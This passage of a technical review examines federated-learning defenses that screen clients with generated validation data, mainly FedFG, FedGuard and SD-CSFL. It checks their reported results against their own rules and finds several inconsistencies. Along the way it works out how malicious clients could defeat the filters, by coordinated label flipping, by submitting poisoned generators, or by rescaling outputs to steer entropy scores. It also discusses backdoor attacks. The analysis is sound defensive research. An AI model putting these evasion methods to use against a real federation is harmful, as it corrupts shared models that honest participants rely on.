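FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, and DPR-PPFL compares the clients' internal representations. FedFG is not always the most accurate method. Some other method beats it under all three attacks when there are two attackers, and under two of the three when there is one. Wang and colleagues write that FedFG outperforms all other methods on skewed Fashion-MNIST, but their table gives the plain median an accuracy of 0.78 and FedFG 0.76 under inner product manipulation with one attacker. FedFG's advantage is consistency, since its accuracy never collapses in these tables, while that of most other methods does in at least one setting.

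Some of the competing methods' results are hard to believe. The median rule scores 0.11 against two MPAF attackers but 0.85 against three. DPR-PPFL scores 0.96 on skewed digits, higher than any method scores on evenly spread digits. On evenly spread MNIST, a geometric median rule scores exactly 0.1104 against one attacker under every attack, which looks more like a failed training run than a weakness to attack. The tables give one value per setting and no measure of variation, so small differences between methods mean little. They also report only the global model's accuracy, so the detection rate and the honest-client rejection rate are unknown.

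GAN-Filter, which matches the description of Zafar and colleagues' method, fails under MPAF in almost every setting. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its need for an unpoisoned global model, since MPAF pushes the model in the same direction every round and eventually poisons it. This failure is good evidence of the circularity in Zafar and colleagues' design, which the four attacks they tested did not expose.

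When the attacks started in round 0 instead of round 20, FedFG failed once, on skewed MNIST with three sign-flipping clients. Its convergence proof assumes that in each round the server identifies exactly the honest clients with probability at least $1-\delta_f$, so it doesn't establish how reliable the filter is. With the step size that Wang and colleagues recommend, the error term from filtering mistakes is proportional to $\delta_f\sqrt{R/Q}$, where $R$ is the number of rounds and $Q$ the number of local training steps. For any fixed failure rate, this term grows as training continues. It disappears only if the filter makes fewer mistakes over time, which the method doesn't guarantee.

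### Who vouches for the generator?

A malicious client in FedGuard or FedFG can corrupt both its own model and the generator that judges it.

Suppose ten clients take part in a FedGuard round and each decoder contributes 100 images. Three malicious clients train their models and decoders on digits relabeled from $l$ to $9-l$. An honest model that is right 95 percent of the time on correctly labeled images scores about 0.67, because it fails on the 300 mislabeled images. A malicious model succeeds only on those 300 and scores about 0.29. A relative threshold still separates the two groups, but a fixed threshold of 0.80 would reject every client. With five malicious clients, both groups score about 0.48 and no threshold can separate them. With six, the malicious models score higher than the honest ones, so a relative threshold would reject the honest clients.

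FedGuard's reported success with 50 percent malicious clients is therefore possible only if the attackers' decoders and models did not support each other in this way. That success would be unsurprising if the attackers' decoders were sound or produced noise, because honest models would still recognize the honest clients' half of the images and broken models would recognize nothing. Against a coordinated attack, however, FedGuard needs an honest majority, as the median does. Validation with Zafar and colleagues' images does not require one.

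FedFG is more exposed because it averages the generators before it filters the clients. Its provisional average does not limit the length of an update, so a client with a weight of one tenth can multiply the change to its generator by ten and more or less choose the generator used to score the round. If the attacker chooses one that swaps all the labels, honest classifiers score almost nothing. If the attacker's classifier uses the same swapped labels, it scores close to 1, the nine honest clients fall below half the average, and the server rejects them. The server also rejects the attacker on its outlier score, because it differs from all the other clients, so a single attacker can leave the server with no update to use.

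The attacker can also submit an honest classifier with a poisoned generator. Both of FedFG's tests check classifiers rather than individual generators, so the client passes and the server includes its generator in the final average too. Even if the client were rejected, it would still influence later rounds, because the server builds the next provisional generator by weighting all clients, including rejected ones, by their accuracy scores. A client that fails only the outlier test therefore keeps nearly its full weight in the next provisional generator.

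Wang and colleagues let malicious clients alter both their classifiers and their generators, and FedFG still worked with some damaged generators in the average. This is probably because the outlier score needs no correct labels, and a broken classifier can stand out even on meaningless features. But these attacks are meant to ruin the global model, and none is designed to subvert the validation itself. *FedFG* leaves more adaptive threats to future work. An easy first fix would be to judge each round's updates with the generator the server accepted in the previous round, and to limit the length of generator updates as FLTrust does for ordinary ones. A client with an honest classifier and a bad generator would still be accepted.

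### Label flipping in a shared generator

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies how far malicious clients can corrupt a generator that a federation trains together. Fifty clients trained a conditional GAN with plain averaging. The malicious clients relabeled all their images of a source class as a target class: 3 as 2 on FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer), 3 as 8 on MNIST, and cat as dog on CIFAR-10. In a stronger variant, they also gave the relabeled images five times the normal weight in training.

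Let $\alpha$ be the share of malicious clients, $p$ the share of source images they relabel, $r$ the extra weight, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ the frequencies of the source and target classes. The generator's idea of the target class then becomes a mixture, in which the source class has the share

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t+\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}$$

With equally common classes, $p=1$ and $r=5$, five malicious clients out of 50 give $\beta=0.5/1.5=1/3$. Under this model, a third of the samples labelled "dog" are therefore cats. Without the extra weight, the share would be one eleventh.

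Shah and Ghosh measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated with real images and is lower when they are more alike. They computed it over all classes together and for the target class alone, here for the variant with extra weight:

| Malicious clients (of 50) | FEMNIST, all classes | FEMNIST, target | MNIST, all classes | MNIST, target | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, target |
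|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 50 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

Five malicious clients raise the overall FID by about 1 percent and the FID of the target class by 44 to 81 percent. A server that checks only the average quality of its generated images would miss the attack. (Shah and Ghosh say that overall FID moves by less than 6 percent on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even at the strongest setting. From the table it is 6.0 and 6.5 percent, and in that setting every client is malicious.)

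They also argue that the attack is hard to detect in the target class, because the deviation from the true class should grow only with the square of $\beta$. Their measurements do not fit this well. From five to ten malicious clients, $\beta$ rises from 0.33 to 0.50, so a quadratic effect should become 2.25 times as large. The increase in target-class FID on FEMNIST becomes 1.6 times as large, close to the 1.5 expected from linear growth. Their other measure of deviation, a divergence between feature distributions, rises from 0.4 to 33 with the first five attackers and only to 38 with the next five. The quadratic formula is an approximation for small $\beta$, and these values are not small. A class-by-class check should therefore work better than their theory suggests, but FID requires real images of each class, and a server that has them would have little need for a generator.

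The mixing of classes should carry over to FedFG, which also averages label-conditioned generators, and a flow-matching network learns false labels as readily as a GAN. The effect on validation looks milder. If a third of the images in one of ten classes are wrong, honest classifiers lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy, far too little to push them below half the average. An attacker would have to corrupt many classes or scale up its generator to get honest clients rejected. FedGuard is better protected against the extra weight, because the server samples from each decoder separately and a client cannot enlarge its share of the images by training harder. These are all inferences, because Shah and Ghosh tested no defense and did not use their generator for validation.

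Some work screens generators directly. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, each client sends the server its generator and training loss. After a warm-up period, the server applies an isolation forest to the losses, which finds unusual values by how few random splits are needed to separate them from the rest, and counts how often each client is flagged. Clients report their own losses, however, so an attacker could lie. An attacker who flips labels might escape detection even with a truthful report, because the local discriminator trains on the same false labels and would score the generator's output as normal.

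### What a decoder reveals

In FedGuard, each client sends the server a decoder that can generate data resembling the client's own, and the server knows which client sent it. Bellafqira and colleagues warn that the synthetic images could reveal sensitive information. The risk is greatest when a client has few examples of a class. If a hospital has three scans of a rare tumor, a decoder that fits them closely may generate images very similar to those scans. Poor images can also reveal information about a client. If a decoder produces convincing samples for eight classes and unrecognizable ones for the other two, the client probably has no data for those two. FedGuard keeps the raw images and the encoder on the client, but this does not prevent either kind of leak.

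Wang and colleagues tested FedFG with gradient inversion, in which an attacker searches for an image that would have produced a client's update. The attack recovered images close to the originals under plain FedAvg. It recovered little more than noise under FedCG and FedFG, because the attacker does not have the extractor that connects images to the rest of the network.

That result covers only one way of recovering a client's images. The extractor in these experiments is small, with two convolutional layers that hold 2,572 of the 61,706 parameters in a standard grayscale LeNet-5, and its output can retain much of the original image. The server can also generate as many features as it likes from each client's generator before averaging the generators. A malicious client has its own extractor, trained to work with the same shared classifier. It could use that extractor to train a network that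 turns features back into images, then give the network to a curious server. Whether those images would be recognizable is an open question that gradient inversion tests cannot settle.

Differential privacy would limit the leak in a way that does not depend on the attack. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

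$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, training without any one patient's scan would have been almost as likely to produce the same decoder. The usual method is to cap each example's effect on a training step and add noise. *DPD-fVAE* (2022) applies this to the decoder of a variational autoencoder that clients train jointly, so a FedGuard client could in principle upload a differentially private decoder. The validation images would degrade most for classes with few scans, where privacy protection is most needed, because noise that hides one scan among three also hides most of what the three have in common.

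Adding noise would not prevent poisoning, because a malicious client can skip that step and upload whatever it likes. A generator trained outside the federation avoids both problems, although someone who plants images on the web may still be able to influence it.

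## How do pretrained image and language models supply validation data?

Alharbi and colleagues' SD-CSFL (Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring for Federated Learning), presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, uses a generator from outside the federation. The server generates the images before training begins and reuses them in every round, so they do not change as the global model changes.

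PDGAN, FedGuard and the method of Zafar and colleagues had already tested clients on generated data when Alharbi and colleagues called their work the first to use synthetic data as a trusted calibration source for defending federated learning. The new parts of their method are the pretrained generator and the score, which measures the uncertainty of a client's model instead of its accuracy.

### From class names to images

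The server starts with a list of class names. For each name, ChatGPT-3.5 generates attributes such as colors, textures, poses and surroundings. The pipeline combines randomly chosen attributes into a prompt, such as one describing a green parrot on a wooden branch in a forest, and Stable Diffusion 2 generates an image from it. Because the attributes are chosen at random, the images within a class vary.

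The 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 come to about 1,450 per class, and the 20,475 for the bird benchmark average exactly 39 per species.

Alharbi and colleagues write in the main text that their prompts asked for non-photorealistic pictures with exaggerated artistic effects and bold brushstrokes, but their appendix calls the resulting images photorealistic. They say they chose the artistic style because abstract images make honest and malicious models differ more in their uncertainty. Their experiments do not compare artistic images with photorealistic generated ones, so the benefit of the style is unproven.

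### Scoring a model by its uncertainty

The server runs each client's model on the images and computes the entropy of its predictions. If the model gives image $j$ a probability $P_{jk}$ of belonging to class $k$, the entropy for that image is

$$H_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{jk}\log P_{jk}$$

The client's score $s_i$ is the average of $H_j$ over the images. With ten classes, a model that gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 0.08. If that probability is 0.90, the entropy is 0.54. The entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, when all ten classes have equal probability. With 525 bird species, the maximum is 6.26.

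Before scoring, the server balances the set by sampling each image with a weight of $1/c_k$, where $c_k$ is the number of images in its class. The server uses the labels only for this step, since the entropy formula does not include them. Entropy therefore has an advantage over accuracy as a score, because a client's prediction is not counted as wrong when Stable Diffusion produces an image that does not match its label.

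The disadvantage is that a model's wrong answers do not count either. Rearranging an honest digit classifier's outputs so that it calls every $l$ a $9-l$ gives each image the same ten probabilities in a different order, so the entropy does not change. Alharbi and colleagues did not test SD-CSFL against label flipping.

An attacker can also adjust the entropy without changing any prediction. A classifier computes a number for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities. For two classes with the numbers 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.37. Doubling both numbers lowers it to 0.09 and halving them raises it to 0.58, but the first class stays more likely. A malicious client can therefore move its score almost anywhere by rescaling the last layer of its network. It wouldn't know which scores the server will accept, but it could estimate them by training a model honestly and generating similar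 images with Stable Diffusion.

### The percentile band

The server accepts clients whose scores lie in the middle of the round's distribution. It chooses a false-positive budget $\delta$ and sets two thresholds:

$$\tau_{\text{low}}=Q_{\delta/2},\qquad \tau_{\text{high}}=Q_{1-\delta/2}$$

Here $Q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of all the clients' scores falls. Alharbi and colleagues use $\delta=0.60$ in all their experiments, so the server keeps clients whose scores are between the 30th and 70th percentiles. It rejects unusually confident models as well as unusually uncertain ones.

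This rule rejects nearly the same number of clients in every round. With 30 clients and the usual interpolation, the lower threshold falls between the ninth and tenth lowest scores and the upper one between the 21st and 22nd, so the server keeps 12 clients and rejects 18 unless some scores are tied. It rejects 18 even if all 30 are honest, whereas the Hampel rule in FedFG can accept everyone in that case.

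Alharbi and colleagues expect most of their attacks to raise entropy. If every malicious client scores higher than every honest one, the rule gives these results:

| Malicious clients (of 30) | Detection rate | Honest-client rejection rate | Malicious share of the accepted clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 18 | 50% | 75% | 75% |

With 12 attackers, the filter rejects the nine with the highest scores and accepts the other three. It also rejects the nine honest clients with the lowest scores. With 18 attackers, it accepts nine attackers and three honest clients, which raises the malicious share from 60 percent to 75 percent. The filter can handle 18 attackers only if about half of them score very low and the other half very high.

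Attackers can do even better by coordinating. If 12 of them submit the same model and it has the highest entropy in the round, their shared score is also the 70th percentile. The rule accepts scores equal to this threshold, so all 12 pass, along with only nine honest clients.

A rejected client does not receive the next global model. It keeps training its own model and rejoins once its score returns to the band. With a 60 percent rejection rate, honest clients will often be rejected, and one that trains alone for several rounds may become more unusual and so harder to readmit.

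Alternatively, the server can send rejected clients the global model with noise added at a scale of $10^{-4}$. Alharbi and colleagues say that this hides the exact parameters and keeps attackers from noticing that the server has flagged them. They also report fluctuating performance and, in some cases, a slightly higher attack success rate, which they attribute to the noise. But noise this small should barely affect a network. The attack success rate more likely rises because malicious clients keep receiving an up-to-date model to attack.

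### Results by attack

Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients, of which 6, 12 or 18 were malicious, and repeated each experiment five times. For CIFAR-10 the clients trained a small network with three convolutional layers, and for the birds they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.9 in the main experiments and 0.5 in some further ones. There were five attacks:

- Inner product manipulation (IPM) disrupts training with updates that are meant to look honest. The formula in the paper moves every parameter by the same amount, with a sign that depends on the gradient and the current weight. This is not the version that Zafar and colleagues tested.
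- A Little Is Enough (ALIE) keeps each parameter within a set number of standard deviations of the honest average.
- A3FL plants a backdoor and keeps optimizing the trigger so that it survives later rounds.
- F3BA plants a backdoor by flipping the signs of a small number of weights that matter little to ordinary predictions.
- CerP tunes the trigger while keeping the poisoned models close to honest ones and different from each other.

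In the backdoor attacks, each malicious client added the trigger to half of its data.

Alharbi and colleagues present most of their results as curves without numbers. With an alpha of 0.9, they report higher accuracy than the competing defenses under IPM and ALIE on both benchmarks, and low attack success rates under the backdoor attacks. Real CIFAR-10 images worked slightly better than generated ones. Unlike FLTrust, FedGuard and Zafar and colleagues' method, none of the ten competing defenses scores clients on a validation set. The experiments therefore do not show whether a pretrained generator is better than 100 trusted photographs or than a generator the server trains itself.

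The appendix gives approximate values for A3FL on CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.5. With 20 percent malicious clients, accuracy was about 0.6 and the attack success rate stayed below 0.2. With 40 percent, accuracy was above 0.5 and the success rate reached 0.4. With 60 percent, accuracy was above 0.4 and the success rate peaked at around 0.6. A backdoor that works on 60 percent of inputs is still serious, although Alharbi and colleagues describe this last result as preventing a full compromise.

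The claimed 80 percent reduction in backdoor success also cannot hold where the success rate is 0.6. An undefended attack succeeds at most 100 percent of the time, so the reduction in those cases is at most 40 percent. The claim of "up to 35% higher detection" is hard to trace because the paper's tables give no detection rates for the competing defenses. In her thesis, *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, Alharbi (2025) describes the 35 percent as a gain in accuracy.

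The paper's explanation of why entropy exposes these attacks is only partly convincing. For ALIE, Alharbi and colleagues argue that noisy updates make predictions nearly uniform, which pushes the score towards its maximum and "inevitably" past the upper threshold. But the threshold is a percentile of the scores, so it rises with them when more than 30 percent of clients attack. The axis of the paper's ALIE plot also ends at 0.7, well below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. For IPM, they acknowledge that malicious scores often fall inside the band.

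The argument for using the score to detect backdoors is stronger. A malicious client trains for two conflicting goals, which could make its model less certain on clean images. The plotted scores for all three backdoor attacks are higher than the honest ones. However, the generated images do not contain the trigger, so the score detects only a side effect of the backdoor.

### Running time

SD-CSFL takes 19.45 seconds per round. FLAME, which clusters the updates and adds noise, takes 37.06 seconds, and FedDF, which trains the global model on the clients' combined predictions, takes 141.71 seconds. RFCL, an earlier clustering defense by Alharbi and others, takes only 2.75 seconds.

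Running the client models on the images probably accounts for most of the computation. If the balanced set is as large as the original CIFAR-10 one, 30 clients require about 436,000 predictions per round. Zafar and colleagues' method requires 2,000 per round with ten clients and 200 images. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, so at the same speed 1,000 clients would take nearly 11 minutes. The thesis lists this as a possible obstacle. Using fewer images would reduce the time.

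The 19.45 seconds exclude image generation, which the server does once in advance. Alharbi and colleagues do not report how long that took. At two seconds per image, generating 14,523 images would take about eight hours. That is acceptable for a model that trains for weeks but not for one whose classes change every day.

### The reported rates do not fit the rule

With 40 percent malicious clients, an alpha of 0.9 and the 30–70 percent band, Alharbi and colleagues report a detection rate of 100 percent and an honest-client rejection rate of 17 percent. The rule as written cannot produce both rates. It rejects 18 clients, so if it rejects all 12 attackers, it also rejects six of the 18 honest clients, or 33 percent. This is the best possible case, and it requires that no more than nine attackers be at either end. If all the attackers score high, the detection rate is 75 percent and the honest-client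 rejection rate is 50 percent, as calculated above.

The same problem affects the other budgets. Multiplying the reported rates by the 12 malicious and 18 honest clients gives the number of clients that the server must have rejected per round:

| Budget $\delta$ | Rejections under the written rule | Rejections implied by the reported rates, alpha 0.9 | Rejections implied by the reported rates, alpha 0.5 |
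|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 16.9 | 17.6 |

For the smallest budget, the reported detection rate of 75 percent at an alpha of 0.9 means nine detected attackers, but the rule rejects only eight clients. Averaging over rounds cannot explain the differences, because the rule rejects the same number of clients in every round. Other ways of calculating percentiles change that number by at most two.

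A typing error is also unlikely, because the paper's F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of rejected clients that really are malicious, match the reported rates in all six settings for 12 malicious and 18 honest clients. The rates seem to come from a filter that rejected about 15 clients at $\delta=0.60$. A one-sided filter that rejected the 15 highest scores would give exactly 100 and 17 percent if the attackers scored highest, but that is not the published algorithm. The paper's plots of individual scores show client numbers only up to 14, which suggests 15 clients instead of 30. Having 15 clients would not explain the rates either, since the rule would then reject 10 of them, including at least four of the nine honest ones.

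The A3FL results are also hard to reconcile with the reported detection rate, which is again 100 percent at an alpha of 0.5 with 40 percent malicious clients. If that rate applied to A3FL in every round, no poisoned update would reach the global model and the backdoor would hardly ever work, but its success rate reached 0.4. The table of detection rates does not name the attack, so the rates may be for an attack that is easier to detect.

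Alharbi's thesis repeats the rule and the table without explaining the mismatch. According to Lancaster University's page for *Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning*, the code is on GitHub. The code may apply a different rule from the published one, in which case the detection rates could be correct and the description of the rule wrong. It has not yet been checked against the published algorithm. Until it is, the accuracy curves may still show that some version of SD-CSFL works, but the detection rates are not good evidence for the rule in the paper.

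The choice of a percentile band is doubtful. Alharbi and colleagues compare it with accepting all scores within $k$ standard deviations of the median, which does not fix the number of rejections. With $k=0.5$ and an alpha of 0.9, this simpler rule detected 93 percent of attackers and rejected 6 percent of honest clients. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.85 for this rule and 0.89 for the percentile band, but the F1 score calculated from the simpler rule's two rates is 0.92. The reported 0.85 is not necessarily a mistake, because averaging F1 over many rounds can lower it somewhat. On more skewed data, the simpler rule clearly does worse, detecting 67 percent of attackers and rejecting 18 percent of honest clients.

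### What a conformal guarantee requires

Alharbi and colleagues claim that the honest-client rejection rate cannot exceed $\delta$ in any round. They base this on conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds on scores. The method requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, but they need not follow a particular distribution.

Suppose a server has scores from 19 clients that it knows to be honest, and a new honest client arrives. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. If the server rejects the client only when its score is higher than all the others, it makes a mistake with a probability of 1/20. More generally, with $n$ honest scores and a threshold at the $k$-th lowest, $s_{(k)}$,

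$$P\big(s_{\text{new}}>s_{(k)}\big)\le 1-\frac{k}{n+1}$$

The argument works because the 19 reference scores come from honest clients. SD-CSFL has no such scores. It takes its thresholds from the clients it is judging, so malicious clients can move the thresholds.

The bound fails if 12 malicious clients have the 12 middle scores. The server then accepts all of them and rejects all 18 honest clients, so the honest-client rejection rate is 100 percent with a budget of 60. The bound also fails when attackers control their scores less precisely. When 18 attackers all score high, the rate is 75 percent, as in the earlier table.

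When there are no attackers, the bound holds only because the rule rejects about 60 percent of clients by construction. The budget also limits how many attackers the server can reject, so it cannot be much smaller. Removing 12 of 30 clients requires a budget of at least about 40 percent, whereas a conventional budget of 5 percent would remove only two.

The 30 client scores are the sample that determines the thresholds, although Alharbi and colleagues call the generated images a calibration set. Generating more images makes each client's score more precise but does not enlarge that sample.

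Malicious scores are also a problem in federated conformal prediction, where clients jointly calibrate a model that outputs a set of likely answers instead of one. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, warn that a small group of malicious clients can seriously undermine the practical value of its coverage guarantees. *PRISM-FCP* (2026) summarizes each client's scores as a vector, measures the distances between these vectors, and removes suspicious clients or reduces their weight before calibrating the threshold. Its purpose differs from SD-CSFL's, but both have to deal with malicious scores.

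*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* shows how generated data can contribute to a valid guarantee. The method requires some trusted real examples and maps their scores onto those of synthetic ones by matching quantiles, without assuming how similar the two kinds of data are. To apply the idea to client updates, a server would need scores from models it knows to be honest. It could train several such models itself, but they would have to vary as much as real clients' models do, which would be hard to ensure without seeing the clients' data.

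### Text, medical data and tables

The filters from Zhao and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues, FedGuard, FedFG and SD-CSFL were all tested on image classification. SD-CSFL uses a language model only to help write prompts, and its validation data are images. We did not search systematically for text, medical or tabular defenses, so others may exist.

GuardFed, for example, generates tabular data with a Gaussian copula, which has to learn from example rows, so the server needs some suitable data first. A server with no data can still use Stable Diffusion to generate images, such as a picture of a truck.

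*Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) uses synthetic data to tune limits on the shared model's internal activations, because backdoors tend to produce abnormal ones. This defense does not score or reject individual clients. A server could combine it with a filter such as SD-CSFL, since a backdoor that passes the filter might still produce abnormal activations.

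SD-CSFL would be easy to adapt to text classification. A language model could write 20 complaints and 20 compliments about a product, each labeled according to which was requested, and the server could test each client's classifier on them. Next-word prediction on a phone keyboard is harder to validate this way. Generated sentences are usually tidier than what people type, so a validation set made of them could favor clients who write formally over those who use slang or mix languages.

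Generated medical images are harder to check. Anyone can see whether Stable Diffusion has drawn a parrot, but judging a generated tissue image takes a pathologist, and synthetic data was partly meant to save pathologists' time. A generator trained on medical images would probably be more accurate than one trained on the general web, but someone would still have to collect those images with the patients' consent, and the server would have to trust that party and its data.

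## How realistic and how class-balanced is generated validation data?

In a good validation set, the images look real, cover the variety within each class and have the right labels, and the classes appear in the right proportions. A generated set can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, twenty copies of one flawless photograph of a parrot look real and have the right label, but show almost none of the variety among parrots.

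### A measure for each property

Researchers usually measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Shah and Ghosh used on their poisoned generators. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$). Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, give the formula as

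$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so two very different sets can have an FID of zero. Suppose half the real images have a feature value of $-1$ and half have $+1$, while three quarters of the generated images have 0 and the rest are split evenly between $-2$ and $+2$. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, although no generated image shares a value with a real one.

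Generative precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. For precision, researchers draw a ball around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbor, and calculate the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. For recall, they draw the balls around the generated images and calculate the share of real images that fall inside them. A generator that produces only realistic images of parrots on branches has high precision but low recall if the real images are more varied.

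*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) reports these measures for 60,000 generated images that imitate CIFAR-10. Three generators released in late 2025 produced the images from prompts that asked for photorealism. The FID is 35.17, the precision 0.244 and the recall 0.263. About three quarters of the generated images therefore lie outside the region that real images occupy, and a similar share of real images lie outside the region of the generated ones. Khan and colleagues attribute the low precision and recall to textures that are smoother than the natural noise of real photographs. The best network trained on real CIFAR-10 images still classifies 96.86 percent of the generated test images correctly, so their content is recognizable.

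Unlike FID, precision and recall, the classification accuracy score depends on the labels of the generated images. To compute it, researchers train a classifier on the generated images with their labels and test it on real images. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) describes a similar comparison, with one ResNet-50 trained on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes and another on real ones. If a digit generator were perfect except that it swapped the labels of 4s and 9s, its FID would be 0 but its classification accuracy score would be about 0.80.

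However, this score measures how well the images train a classifier, which is harder than detecting a damaged one. A classifier trained on ten correct images per class would perform poorly, yet Valadi and colleagues report substantial robustness with a validation set of that size.

Class proportions only require counting. The table shows how each measure should respond to a single flaw in an otherwise good set.

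| Flaw | FID | Precision | Recall | Classification accuracy score | Class counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures too smooth | Worse | Low | Low | May stay high | Equal |
| One image per class, repeated | Worse | High | Low | Low | Equal |
| Labels of two classes swapped | No change | No change | No change | Lower | Equal |
| 90 percent of images from one class | Worse | Little change | Little change | Somewhat lower | Unequal |

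All of these measures except class counts require real images. Researchers can compute all of them on a benchmark, but a server without real data can only count labels, which is the least informative check.

### Mode collapse

GAN training rewards a generator for fooling the discriminator and only indirectly for variety. If one style of 7 fools the discriminator, the generator can produce that 7 almost regardless of the random noise it receives. The discriminator then learns to reject it, and the generator may switch to another style instead of producing both. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster in the data, such as 7s with a crossbar. Khan and colleagues list it among the limitations of early GANs. A conditional GAN can produce exactly as many images of each class as the server requests and still suffer mode collapse within each class.

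The generator in Zafar and colleagues' method may be more prone to this because its loss only requires the global model to recognize the requested class. Repeating one confidently classified image per class is enough to make the loss very small, and the global model, unlike a discriminator, does not learn to reject repeats.

As evidence of variety, Zafar and colleagues show a toy example in which two-dimensional generated points spread across the whole space. To make the figure clearer, they removed points that were too close together, so the figure shows which regions the generator reached but not how many samples fell in each. An image generator, which has to set hundreds or thousands of pixels, could also behave quite differently.

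Mode collapse makes a client's score less precise. If a model's true accuracy is 0.90, its measured accuracy on 200 independent images has a standard error of about 0.02. If the 20 images of each class are copies of one another, the server effectively has only ten images, and the standard error rises to nearly 0.10, so a single image could decide whether a client passes.

### Do generated images rank classifiers correctly?

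A server can use generated images to filter clients only if better models score higher on them. A relative threshold depends mainly on the order of the scores, while a fixed threshold also depends on their absolute values. The closest general tests compare many classifiers on real and generated test sets.

Khan and colleagues tested 17 networks trained for CIFAR-10. Agreement between two rankings of $n$ models can be measured by Spearman's correlation,

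$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for opposite ones. Calculated from their results, it is 0.95, so the generated images put the networks in nearly the right order. Every network scored lower on them than on real images, by between 1.8 and 9.1 percentage points.

The high correlation comes mostly from large differences in accuracy between networks. Six of the 17 networks have accuracies between 93.66 and 94.06 percent on real images, and among those six the correlation is only 0.56. Honest clients' models can be this close in accuracy, and then their ranking on generated images is a poor guide to their ranking on real ones.

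The networks' earlier training also affected their scores. The seven with weights from CIFAR-10 training lost 7.4 to 9.1 points on the generated images. Nine of the ten first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, lost 1.8 to 4.3. This matters less in a federation, where clients usually start from the same weights. But clients train on different data, and Khan and colleagues did not test models trained on different shares of the data.

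Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran a larger test on face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They compared 12 synthetic face sets with seven real benchmarks by ranking 24 models on each. The table covers six of the synthetic sets. The correlations are averages over the real benchmarks and four error measures, and the FID ranges cover five of the benchmarks.

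| Synthetic set | Rank correlation with real benchmarks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 37–68 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | 230–352 |

The best two sets agree with the real benchmarks about as well as those benchmarks agree with each other. ControlFace10k tends to rank models in reverse order, so a server using it would tend to prefer worse models. ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE are the two sets in the study designed for benchmarking. CemiFace has the lowest FID but ranks models less well than MorphFace and Vec2Face, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is necessary but not sufficient. They consider diversity the main influence on benchmarking quality. In ControlFace10k, for example, images of different people are too similar.

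The models' ranking carried over from synthetic to real faces better than their scores did. Accuracy on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from accuracy on the real benchmarks by about 3 percentage points on average. The average difference was 24 points on the strictest measure, the share of genuine matches a model rejects when it may not accept any false ones. These results favor relative thresholds over fixed ones. However, seven of the 24 models were trained on synthetic faces, some of them from generators that also supplied test sets, which may have distorted the rankings.

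A test set can also be so easy that it ranks models poorly. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports that one language model wrote such easy questions that the models under test had nearly the same accuracy, and the rank correlation with a human-written benchmark fell to 0.753. Image generators may cause the same problem if they mostly produce easy, typical examples, such as a whole truck seen from the side in good light. An undamaged model and a slightly damaged one could both classify every such truck correctly.

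### Good scores on generated images, bad results on real ones

None of these comparisons included a poisoned model, but Khan and colleagues did test networks that had received extra training on the generated images. ViT-Base and ConvNeXtV2-Base then scored 99.85 and 99.81 percent on generated test images, but 95.12 and 73.63 percent on real ones. A gap of 0.04 points on generated images corresponded to a gap of more than 21 points on real images. The order of all 17 networks stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but a server could not have set a sensible threshold from the scores on generated images.

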